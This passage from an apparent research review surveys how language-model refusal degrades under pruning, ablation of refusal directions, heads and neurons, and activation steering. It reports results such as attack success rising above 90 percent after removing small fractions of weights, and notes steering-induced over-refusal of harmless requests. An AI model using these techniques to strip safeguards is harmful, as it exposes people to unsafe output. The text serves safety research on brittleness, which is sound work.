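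Pruning also reduced performance more than quantization did for the same memory savings. Tülu-2-13B scored 51.3 percent on MMLU with half its weights removed, compared with 56.7 percent when stored in 8 bits.

There is less evidence on refusal itself. In the vision-language study described earlier, refusal dropped sharply as pruning increased from 30 to 50 percent of weights. When Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from four small models, refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. Retraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on only 1 million tokens that included safety examples restored its original behavior, including its refusal of many harmless prompts.

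### Finding the weights behind refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used pruning scores to find out which weights refusal depends on. They studied Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat with two sets of examples. The safety set paired harmful requests with the model's own refusals, and the utility set paired ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. For each set, they scored every weight with SNIP, an older pruning method:

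importance = average of |weight × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error on an example changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero.

Simply removing the weights with the highest safety scores did disable refusal, but it also cut the 7B model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests from 58 to about 35 percent. Guessing would earn about 37.5 percent, so the model was useless. A model needs many of the same weights to understand a request and to refuse it. Wei and colleagues therefore took a set difference:

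removed weights = (top weights for safety) − (top weights for utility)

About half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights, and this step spares them.

The low-rank version changes patterns across a whole weight matrix instead of removing single weights. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another and is a sum of simple components, or ranks. A typical matrix in Llama2-7B has 4,096 of them. Wei and colleagues found the output directions that matter most for refusals and those that matter most for ordinary answers. They then subtracted the part of each matrix that contributes to the refusal directions and is at right angles to the ordinary ones.

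They tested each damaged model on 100 AdvBench requests and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) both in ordinary use with a system prompt and under attack, with adversarial text added to the request and no system prompt.

| Model | Removed | ASR, ordinary use | ASR, under attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.46% of weights | 6% | 94% | 55% |
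| 7B | 0.94% of weights | 21% | 97% | 55% |
| 7B | 2.03% of weights | 81% | 97% | 51% |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 51% |
| 7B | 6 of 4,096 ranks | 71% | 97% | 59% |
| 13B | 0.53% of weights | 13% | 84% | 60% |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 96% | 98% | 54% |
| 13B | 120 of 5,120 ranks | 91% | 100% | 52% |

According to the study's summary, removing about 3 percent of the weights or 2.5 percent of the ranks raises ASR from 0 to over 90 percent while mostly preserving utility. "Mostly" is generous for weight removal, which lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 58 to 51 percent, a loss of about a third of its lead over guessing. The low-rank result is better evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability, because removing six ranks left accuracy intact. In ordinary use, though, the model with those ranks removed still refused 29 percent of the requests.

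Removing 0.53 percent of the 13B model's weights destroyed most of its resistance to attacks. The intact model withstood all of the adversarial text. The pruned model still refused 87 percent of harmful requests in ordinary use, but only 16 percent under attack. The refusal margin had presumably shrunk on most prompts without yet reaching zero, so a test with plain requests would have missed most of the damage.

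Targeted pruning removes most of the 7B model's refusals in ordinary use after only a small fraction of the weights is gone, but the loss is gradual. The model loses a tenth of its refusals when slightly under 1 percent of the weights are pruned and nine tenths at about 2.4 percent. The range between those two points is wider than the range before the first. This curve is approximate because Wei and colleagues chose a separate set of weights for each point. They also searched many combinations and reported the most damaging, so the figures are close to the worst case.

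### Sparsity as an index of brittleness

Wei and colleagues suggest that the size of the safety-critical region could measure how brittle a model's safety is. A model that stops refusing harmful requests after 1 percent of its weights are removed would be more brittle than one that stops only after 10 percent are removed. This measures how much targeted damage the model's safety can tolerate, and it doesn't require a collection of jailbreaks, which go out of date.

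By this index, the larger Llama2 model (13B) is more brittle than the smaller one (7B), since it lost nearly all its refusals when 1.72 percent of its weights were removed, compared with 2.41 percent for the smaller model. But the larger model had to lose more weights, roughly 220 million compared with 160 million, and it also had a wider safety basin under random noise. The index also depends on the unit, since removing either 2.41 percent of the weights or 0.15 percent of the ranks disables most refusals in the 7B model. And it is only an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller region. Comparing two models would require the same search, the same unit and the same limit on lost capability.

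Later studies find regions of similar size. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several in which removing 1 to 5 percent of neurons substantially weakened safety with little effect on general ability.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

One possible explanation for why refusal might depend on so little of a model starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes this as the hypothesis that alignment training changes only the format in which a model interacts with users, while the model's knowledge and abilities come from its earlier training on large amounts of text.

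Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge to do so. Safety training therefore only has to teach it to decide whether to fulfill or refuse the request, and to give it a simple way of refusing. They propose that the refusal mechanism has "reserved fallback options," meaning several standard refusals, such as saying it is unable to help or is bound by guidelines. Neither making the decision nor producing the refusal should require many of the model's components.

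To test this, they removed whole neurons and channels instead of single weights. They scored each by how much its activation varied across safety or utility examples, and by the size of the weights it feeds. They called units that scored much higher for safety than for utility "exclusive safety units." In Llama2-7B-Chat, these made up 1.3 percent of all units. Removing them raised ASR from 18 to 84 percent without a system prompt, while accuracy fell from 58.3 to 56.9 percent. With a system prompt, ASR rose only from 3 to 19 percent. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4 percent of the units raised ASR to 80 percent even with a system prompt.

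Li and Kim also looked for the yes-or-no decision in the activations. They compared a harmful request alone with the same request followed by the start of a refusal or of a helpful answer. The activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal in safety-trained models, and closer to those for the helpful answer in models without safety training. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient.

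The fallback wordings all depend on the same earlier decision to refuse, so they do not provide functional redundancy. The high attack success rate (ASR) after so little pruning suggests that this shared dependence is a real problem.

Refusal can depend on a small critical part of the model and still involve much more of it. Li and Kim class about 70 percent of Llama2-7B-Chat's units as serving both safety and utility, and they say that safety relies on the units that serve only safety but also involves others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment but not all of it, because reasoning and the use of context also matter.

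### Pruning that improves or protects safety

If removing some weights makes a model less safe, removing others might make it safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* tests this by using a version of Wanda to score each weight twice, once on the model's unsafe answers and once on its safe ones. It then repeatedly finds the component with the highest ratio of unsafe to safe scores, deletes a tenth of that component's weights and recalculates, until at least 3 percent of the model's weights are gone.

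In Mistral-7B, pruning reduced unsafe answers from 22.8 to 1.2 percent and successful attacks by PAIR, a method that writes jailbreaks automatically, from 54.0 to 21.8 percent. But over-refusal doubled from 22.7 to 46.0 percent, and the utility score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. The pruned model predicted the words of harmful requests as well as before, so its comprehension of them was apparently intact, but it gave a lower probability to the first words of unsafe answers. In this model, pruning seems to have shifted the balance toward refusing in general. Pruning doesn't always have this effect. In a Llama-3 model whose safety had been weakened by fine-tuning, both unsafe answers and over-refusal fell.

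Other methods from 2025 try to keep pruning from harming safety. Patel and colleagues choose which channels to use while the model runs. Their method uses a small probe to estimate the activations for incoming prompts, then compares them with records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activations look more like the harmful ones, the method protects the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and prunes among the rest. At a pruning ratio of 30 percent, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 38 percent under the standard method. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about how often the pruned model wrongly answered. Its table gives a rate 6 points lower than the standard method's, while its text gives one 14 points lower. The method also provides no protection when the probe causes a harmful prompt to be misclassified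 as harmless.

In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues delete the layers of a fine-tuning add-on that pull the model away from its safety training.

### The same share, different weights

Wei and colleagues also tried pruning the weights least important for refusal first. In ordinary use, Llama2-7B-chat's ASR stayed close to zero until 55 percent of the weights had been removed. While the model remained useful, this pruning even made it slightly harder to attack. By contrast, removing 10 percent of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 50 percent and noticeably weakened safety. Li and Kim found a similar contrast when they removed the 14.8 percent of units that scored lowest for safety and utility combined. Without a system prompt, this raised ASR by one point, while removing the 1.3 percent of units exclusive to safety raised it by 66 points.

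Pruning about 3 percent of the weights made one model answer nearly every harmful request and another answer almost none. Deleting the same share at random does little to refusal because it removes few of the weights that refusal depends on. If those weights make up 2.4 percent of the model, deleting a random 3 percent of the model removes only 3 percent of them, or about 0.07 percent of all weights. Removing half of them by chance would require deleting half of the model, which would leave it barely able to write a sentence. The effect on refusal depends on the share of these critical weights lost, which can't be determined from a pruned model's stated sparsity.

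## Ablation of directions, attention heads and neurons

Ablation switches off one part of a model and leaves the rest running. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, it needed that part to refuse. Researchers often run the opposite test too, activating the part on harmless requests to see whether that alone causes a refusal.

Either outcome of an ablation can mislead. A model that stops refusing may have lost a more general ability, such as understanding the request. Researchers usually check for this by testing the model on harmless requests and ordinary skills, and they can also compare the result with the effect of removing random parts. A model that keeps refusing may never have used the removed part, or another part may have taken over. To tell which, researchers have to remove both parts. Two mechanisms are functionally redundant if the model still refuses after losing either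 one alone but stops after losing both.

### What each kind of ablation removes

The residual stream is a list of 1,536 numbers in a small Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in a larger one. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list. Removing it subtracts however much of the pattern the activations contain:

new activation = old activation − (amount along the direction) × direction

If an activation had only two numbers, (5, 1), it would contain 3.8 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8), because 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8. Subtracting 3.8 times the direction leaves (2.72, −2.04), which contains none of it. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays the same.

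Attention heads and neurons are components of the network. Switching off a head removes all the information it moves between tokens, whether or not that information concerns refusal. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

Many heads and neurons write along the same direction. Removing that direction throughout the model deletes that part of all their outputs at once, and later layers cannot write it back. If only one head is removed, later layers can compensate. Removing a direction is therefore like the single event that disables every pathway in the redundancy model, and it provides little evidence about whether individual components could compensate for one another.

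### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed candidate refusal directions by averaging activations at several places, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model least in other ways.

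The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Without the direction, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Their own results show that whether the direction is necessary depends on the conditions. In a test with 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 70B without the direction gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4 percent with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For the 7-billion-weight version, the default prompt lowered the rate from 79.9 to 22.6 percent. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 75 and 84 percent of the requests, and the system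 prompt made little difference. Explicit instructions evidently let Llama-2 avoid most harmful answers without relying on this direction. The researchers' further analysis suggests that the wording of the system prompts doesn't fully explain the contrast, and that the two model families may respond differently to such instructions in general.

Researchers can also remove part of a direction and measure how the effect grows as they remove more. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this in four models, removing only the dimensions where the direction has its largest values. Removing about a tenth of the dimensions produced up to half of the full effect, and removing about half produced more than 90 percent. Refusals are therefore lost gradually as more of the direction is removed. Most studies remove the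 whole direction and report a single before-and-after comparison, which can't show this gradual loss.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for directions that strengthen refusal steadily when added, and whose removal stops refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. In every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found whole families of such directions, which they call cones. A cone built from n perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ contains every mixture

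r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative. A two-dimensional cone, for example, contains every direction between two perpendicular arrows.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions. They drew 256 directions from each cone and tested them one at a time. More of the sampled directions had little effect as the number of dimensions grew, but the increase was slower in larger Qwen models, possibly because their longer activation vectors have room for more distinct directions.

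Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered activations. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They still found several directions that met this condition, and each raised the attack success rate (ASR) much more than a random direction did, though directions found later in the search had weaker effects.

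The researchers then removed several independent directions together in Gemma-2-2B. The attack success rate rose with each additional direction removed. At four directions, it exceeded the rate from removing the single averaged direction, and it rose little after that. This is good evidence that several directions contribute to refusal, but they may be less distinct than they appear, since the researchers optimized all of them toward the same sample answers.

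Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They also computed one direction from all the categories mixed together. The table gives the share of refusals that each kind of direction removed from a common set of requests.

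| Model | Direction from one category | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |

Geometry explains some of this contrast. Suppose every pair of the 11 directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing one direction then removes 25 percent (0.5²) of the squared length of each of the others, while removing their average removes 55 percent of the squared length of all 11. Averaging also cancels much of what is specific to each category and leaves what the categories share. This agrees with a separate analysis in which Joad and colleagues broke activations down into features and found a small core that was active in all kinds of refusal, along with many other features that appeared in only one or a few.

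The exact figures call for some caution because the paper's text and table are hard to reconcile. According to the text, removing the general safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, while the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in the other categories. According to the table, removing the same direction eliminated only 1.8 percent of refusals in Gemma.

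### Why several directions are not several safeguards

Removing one direction can disable refusal even when many directions influence it. Suppose three directions each add 2 points to a model's score for refusing, and complying scores 5. The refusal margin is 6 − 5 = 1. Removing any one direction lowers the margin to −1, and the model complies. Strengthening any of the three would make refusal more likely, but none compensates for the loss of another.

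Now suppose that complying scores only 1. The margin is 5, and the model still refuses after losing any two of the three directions. Only this second model is functionally redundant, although both have the same number of refusal directions, so counting directions cannot establish redundancy. The ablation results suggest that ordinary models are closer to the first case, at least when no system prompt helps them refuse. Removing one direction can also weaken others downstream, which makes refusal easier to lose.

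Some studies use "redundant" more loosely. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing the 1 percent of neurons most relevant to refusal in four models. The two selections shared only 3 to 6 percent of their combined neurons, compared with 0.5 percent for a random selection, yet researchers could install refusal with either. The study concludes that refusal occupies a redundant subspace. This shows that there are many ways to produce a refusal, but not that a model keeps refusing after it loses one of them.

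Siu and colleagues came closer to testing redundancy. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of chosen attention and MLP layers and let the other layers write it as usual. Removing it from 28 to 48 percent of the layers they considered produced 88 to 101 percent of the full effect. When they removed it from only the remaining layers, the attack success rate was 1.6 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 percent in Phi-4-mini, but 17.8 percent in a Mistral model and 34.6 percent in Qwen3-4B.

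They suggest that the last two models encode refusal more redundantly, but the opposite seems more likely. If either group of layers could sustain refusal alone, damaging only one group would do little harm. In Qwen3-4B, damaging either group removed refusals, so many of those refusals depended on both. Refusal in that model is more widely distributed, so damage in more places can disrupt it unless the parts can replace one another.

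### Loss against the number of heads removed

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off more and more of the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction in four models, and measured how harmful the models became. Three of the models have 1,024 heads and Qwen-2 has 784. The researchers used 50 harmful requests, and another model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers.

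Switching off a moderate number of attention heads made harmful answers much more common. With 50 heads off, about 5 percent of its total, Llama-3 gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. The study stops at around 200 heads, about a fifth of the total, because the models' replies became very short or incoherent and the curve would no longer measure refusal. When Huang and colleagues retrained the models while randomly switching off heads, the models lost their safe behavior much more gradually.

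One of the original models, Qwen, appeared to become more cautious as the damage increased. A growing share of its replies began "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by":

| Heads switched off | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of such replies | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 46% |

A search for stock refusal phrases would probably count many of these replies as refusals, and a judge looking for harmful content would call them harmless. On either measure, safety could seem to recover between 100 and 200 ablated heads. The researchers attribute the replies to growing uncertainty or incoherence. Harmless requests would help test this explanation, because a confused model should respond to a question about cooking in the same way.

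In this experiment, the researchers ranked the heads separately for each request, so a dose of 50 means a somewhat different set of heads each time. Ablating one fixed set might do less damage, but the difference may be small, since several of Llama-2's heads ranked near the top for all 50 requests.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single attention head or whole attention layer in small models whose removal selectively disabled refusal. This is compatible with a collapse after removing 50 heads, because if several heads each contribute a little, or can compensate for one another, removing them one at a time will make each look unimportant.

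### Neurons and model size

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) identified the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. They set these activations to zero in eight models and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the models refused.

| Model | Refused, intact | Refused, neurons off | Share of refusals lost |
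|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

According to the paper's summary, refusals fell by more than half, but this was not true of the two 3-billion-parameter models. The results give no sign that larger models have more redundancy, since in both families the largest model lost a bigger share of its refusals than the smallest. The comparison is slightly unfair to large models, because 0.1 percent of their neurons is many more neurons than in a small model. Still, if scale alone created backups, one would expect the other 99.9 percent of neurons to maintain refusal in the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, and they did not.

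Differences between individual models are less certain. In a second test on 100 harmful prompts, the intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 43.4 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the first test. Herring and colleagues attribute this to having used fewer example prompts to choose the neurons, but that choice cannot affect an intact model. Llama-3.1-8B lost 94 percent of its refusals in the second test, compared with 62 percent in the first.

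The second test also scaled the chosen activations down in steps. The average refusal rate of the eight models fell with every step, while their exam accuracy stayed within a point of the original and their text did not become repetitive. The average would look gradual even if each model's refusal rate dropped suddenly at a different step, so little can be inferred from it about how suddenly any one model fails.

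The researchers counted refusals by keyword, which may overstate the harm. When a judge model rated how harmful the answers were, harmfulness scores rose by an average of 31 percent for Qwen but only 6 percent for Llama. In many cases, Llama apparently stopped refusing without giving a useful harmful answer.

Herring and colleagues also ran the search on versions of the models without safety training. They found similar neurons in the same late layers, but switching them off changed what the models wrote about and had little effect on refusal. Safety training seems to link refusal to an existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which may be why refusal depends so heavily on so few neurons.

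### Self-repair

Sometimes a model compensates for damage while it is running. Later components change their outputs when an earlier one disappears, with no retraining. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by comparing two quantities:

self-repair = the component's direct contribution − the actual fall in the answer's score

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

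McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, so that the layer passed on realistic but irrelevant information. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.

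In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. On average they did not restore all of it. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was their cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident and so favor networks that still work when this happens.

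Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and general text in several model families. Self-repair appeared in many later layers, but it was partial and irregular. For the same head, the model might recover almost none of the loss on one word and more than all of it on another.

Much of this self-repair may come from rescaling rather than from other components compensating for the missing head. Before a transformer scores the next word, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that is left. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10. If the remaining 9.5 grows by 2 percent, the model regains 0.19, or 38 percent of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling may account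 for around 30 percent of self-repair.

Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Here too, nothing has replaced the head. The two researchers also discuss a hypothesis that is closer to real backup, in which many heads can do the same task and a later one does it only if no earlier one has. They found some support for this, but it doesn't seem to fit some tasks. They warn that ablation can put a model into states that no input would produce, where its responses may mean little.

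Self-repair could preserve refusal by keeping the margin above zero. Suppose a component directly contributes 4 points to a margin of 3. Without self-repair, removing it lowers the margin to -1 and the model stops refusing. If later layers restore 70 percent of the loss, the margin falls only to 1.8 and the model still refuses. Self-repair could also hide the extent of the damage, since the refusal rate would stay level until the compensating components failed too.

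### Evidence of self-repair in refusal

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, provide the closest evidence. They used sparse autoencoders to find activation features whose removal stops Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B from refusing. To their surprise, many of these features (1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter.

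Prakash and colleagues found that removing only the active features broke far fewer refusals than removing the inactive ones as well. Out of 861 harmful requests, the number that got through fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Since switching off a feature that stays inactive should change nothing, the researchers conclude that the inactive features switch on when the active ones are removed, and keep the refusal going.

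On those prompts, refusal is functionally redundant, because it survives without the active features or without the dormant ones, but not without both. The backup is limited, since hundreds of Llama's refusals failed even with the dormant features in place. The inference assumes that the dormant features would have stayed inactive while the intact model wrote its reply, not only while it read the prompt.

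In contrast, removing one of the perpendicular directions that Wollschläger and colleagues examined weakened the other instead of strengthening it, so the damage spread. The two findings can both be true, because features and directions are different units and a model may compensate for losing some but not others. Neither study measured how much of a lost refusal margin later layers restore, so neither provides a figure to compare with the 70 percent for factual recall.

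## Activation steering at increasing strength

Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Steering along a refusal direction with a positive strength pushes the model toward refusing, and a negative strength pushes it toward complying. Steering can shift the activations by any amount, whereas ablation can only remove what they already contain. Because the strength can take any value, a degradation curve plotted against it can have many more points than one plotted against the number of bits.

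Steering is closer to the shift d in the margin model than other kinds of damage are, because it moves every prompt's activations by the same distance in the same direction. If the margin changes in proportion to the steering strength, the curve directly shows how margins vary across prompts.

At low strengths, steering has no visible effect. At higher strengths, refusal rises or falls but the text stays coherent. At very high strengths, the model writes gibberish. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has lost only refusal or has broken down generally, so a study also needs to report how much of the output is gibberish.

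### Eleven refusal directions

Joad and colleagues steered models toward refusal using the same 11 category directions they had ablated. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused harmless requests when steered with four of them.

| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
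| Questions that treat the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete questions | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

The seven directions from safety and content-policy refusals reach 50 percent over-refusal at steering strengths of 18 to 26. The other four, from requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human, reach it at strengths of 40 to 63. These strengths are estimated by linear interpolation between the measured points.

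The slower directions probably need more strength because refusal depends mostly on a component that all the directions share, and the slower ones point only partly along it. Length can't explain the difference, since all the directions have the same length. The crime direction reaches 50 percent at a strength of about 23. Dividing 23 by the crime direction's cosine similarity with each slower direction predicts strengths of 40 to 57, close to the measured range. The rule is rough, since it predicts 29 for the advice direction, which needs only 18.

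The figures at strength 10 are doubtful. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse exactly half of the harmless ones. Adding a refusal direction should not lower that share, yet it fell to between 20 and 29 percent. At the same strength, Gemma already refused 89 to 97 percent of the harmful requests, which left little room to rise further.

In Llama-3-8B, a steering strength of 0.25 had no visible effect. At 1.0, the model refused 30 to 34 percent of harmless requests, up from 26 percent, and at 2.5 it refused 70 to 100 percent. Most of the rise happened between 1.0 and 2.5, but no strengths in between were measured, so the range over which it happened is unknown.

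Both models refused nearly every request, so the change was selective only in the sense that the replies were still recognizable as refusals. The directions differed mainly in the reasons the models gave for refusing. With the direction from questions that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction from incomplete questions, 76 percent said the request was unclear.

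The effect also varies between model families. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions the models couldn't answer, then steered them. Refusals of acceptable requests rose most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma.

### How much steering each prompt needs

Steering away from refusal tests the loss of safe behavior more directly. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) subtracted refusal directions from the activations of Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests and added them on harmless ones. For each prompt, they looked for the lowest steering strength that switched the model between refusing and complying. A judge model labeled every reply as refusal, compliance, off-topic text or gibberish, so broken text did not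 count as compliance.

The table gives the median flipping strength for a direction computed from all the example data. One unit on the paper's scale moves the activations by 1.36 in Tülu and 1.14 in Llama.

| Test prompts | Flip | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (HarmBench) | to compliance | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful (StrongREJECT) | to compliance | 5 | 6.5 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking (OR-Bench) | to refusal | 1 | 2 |
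| Harmless but suspicious-looking (XSTest) | to refusal | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary harmless (Alpaca) | to refusal | 5 | 6 |

These strengths in effect measure the margin. Harmless requests that look suspicious are closer to the boundary than ordinary ones, as the margin model would suggest, so the over-refusal curve depends heavily on which harmless prompts a study uses.

About 95 percent of the harmful requests in Tülu and 92 percent in Llama flipped to compliance at some steering strength. Only 2.2 percent of all prompts in Tülu and 3.2 percent in Llama led to degenerate output, so nearly all of the change was selective. The totals overstate the effect of any single strength because they count a prompt that flipped at any of the strengths tested.

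### Refusal that rises and then collapses

Steering a model more strongly toward refusal can make it refuse less. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered two small Qwen3 models along a feature that is active during refusals. The share of harmful requests the models refused rose to a peak at a steering strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell almost to zero as the strength increased further.

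In the main experiments, which used strengths near the peak, steering raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on XSTest from 68.5 to 95.0 percent for unsafe prompts and from 3.2 to 51.6 percent for safe ones. These results probably belong to the selective regime, and the fall in refusals past the peak probably belongs to the breakdown regime. He et al. attribute the fall to disruption of the model's reasoning. But they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and did not report how much of the output was degenerate text, so the model could have given useful answers to some of the harmful requests it stopped refusing.

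Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, also measured coherence. When OLMo-2-7B, running as an agent that uses tools, was steered toward refusal at a strength of 30, the effect was 0.995 out of a maximum of 1, but only 23 percent of outputs were coherent. At a strength of 43, the effect was gone and only 1 percent of outputs were coherent. The model was therefore already breaking down when the steering effect peaked.

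The collapse also distorted the curve fit. The fitted curve put the steering strength needed for half the effect at 37.1 for the agent, about 20 units higher than for the same model in chat. When estimated directly from the measurements, the strength needed was 3.6 units lower than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

Joad and colleagues' data may show the start of a similar decline. They also steered Llama along directions built from autoencoder features. When the strength increased from 1.0 to 1.2, refusal of harmful requests fell from 97 to 77 percent for the incomplete-question direction and from 96 to 83 percent for the advice direction, although they write that refusal rose steadily with strength. Refusal of harmless requests stayed at 95 percent or higher for both directions.

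### Random directions and random noise

When He et al. also steered Qwen3-4B along a randomly chosen feature, it refused only 2.3 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 68.5 percent without steering. In 2,500 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction. Steering along the random feature should therefore barely have moved the activations along the refusal direction, so a general breakdown of the model is the likelier cause of the drop.

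If the random feature was applied at the same strength as the refusal feature, then at the peak of the inverted U, a push of that size in an arbitrary direction was already enough to eliminate refusals. The refusal feature would then have been raising refusals despite considerable general damage to the model. Joad and colleagues found much weaker and less regular effects from random features, perhaps because they used smaller pushes relative to the activations.

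Steering along a poorly chosen direction can make a model break down before it changes much of the target behavior selectively. In one of Bodin and colleagues' tests on Llama, a skewed choice of examples gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to their main one. Steering with it switched only 29 percent of harmful requests from refusal to compliance, while 41 percent of all prompts produced degenerate output. The range of strengths at which steering is selective therefore depends on the direction as well as the model.

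Steering along a random direction pushes every token the same way. Random noise drawn afresh for each token partly cancels out, so its effect is less likely to build up over a long reply. Noise can still remove refusals, as in the study of looped language models described earlier, but few of the replies that replaced refusals there gave an attacker useful help. Well-aimed steering is more dangerous because it can remove most refusals while the model still writes coherent answers.

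### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which is higher when a smaller dose is enough, from its efficacy, the largest effect it can produce. Pinto applies this distinction to steering and measures potency by the strength at which a fitted curve reaches half its full effect. Pinto's second measure, "coherent efficacy," is narrower than efficacy in pharmacology and concerns whether the output is still coherent at a given strength.

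Researchers often choose a steering strength in ordinary chat and then use it in an agent, a model that works in several steps and calls tools. To compare the two settings, they may divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at a single strength. This ratio mixes potency with efficacy. Suppose the effect at strength s follows a common S-shaped curve:

effect = maximum × s⁴ / (s⁴ + m⁴)

Here m is the strength that gives half the maximum effect. Suppose the maximum is the same in both settings, but m is 10 in the agent and 20 in chat. At a strength of 10, the effect is 50 percent of the maximum in the agent and 5.9 percent in chat, a ratio of 8.5. At a strength of 40, the ratio is 1.06. The agent therefore looks far more responsive when the settings are compared at 10, but they look nearly the same at 40.

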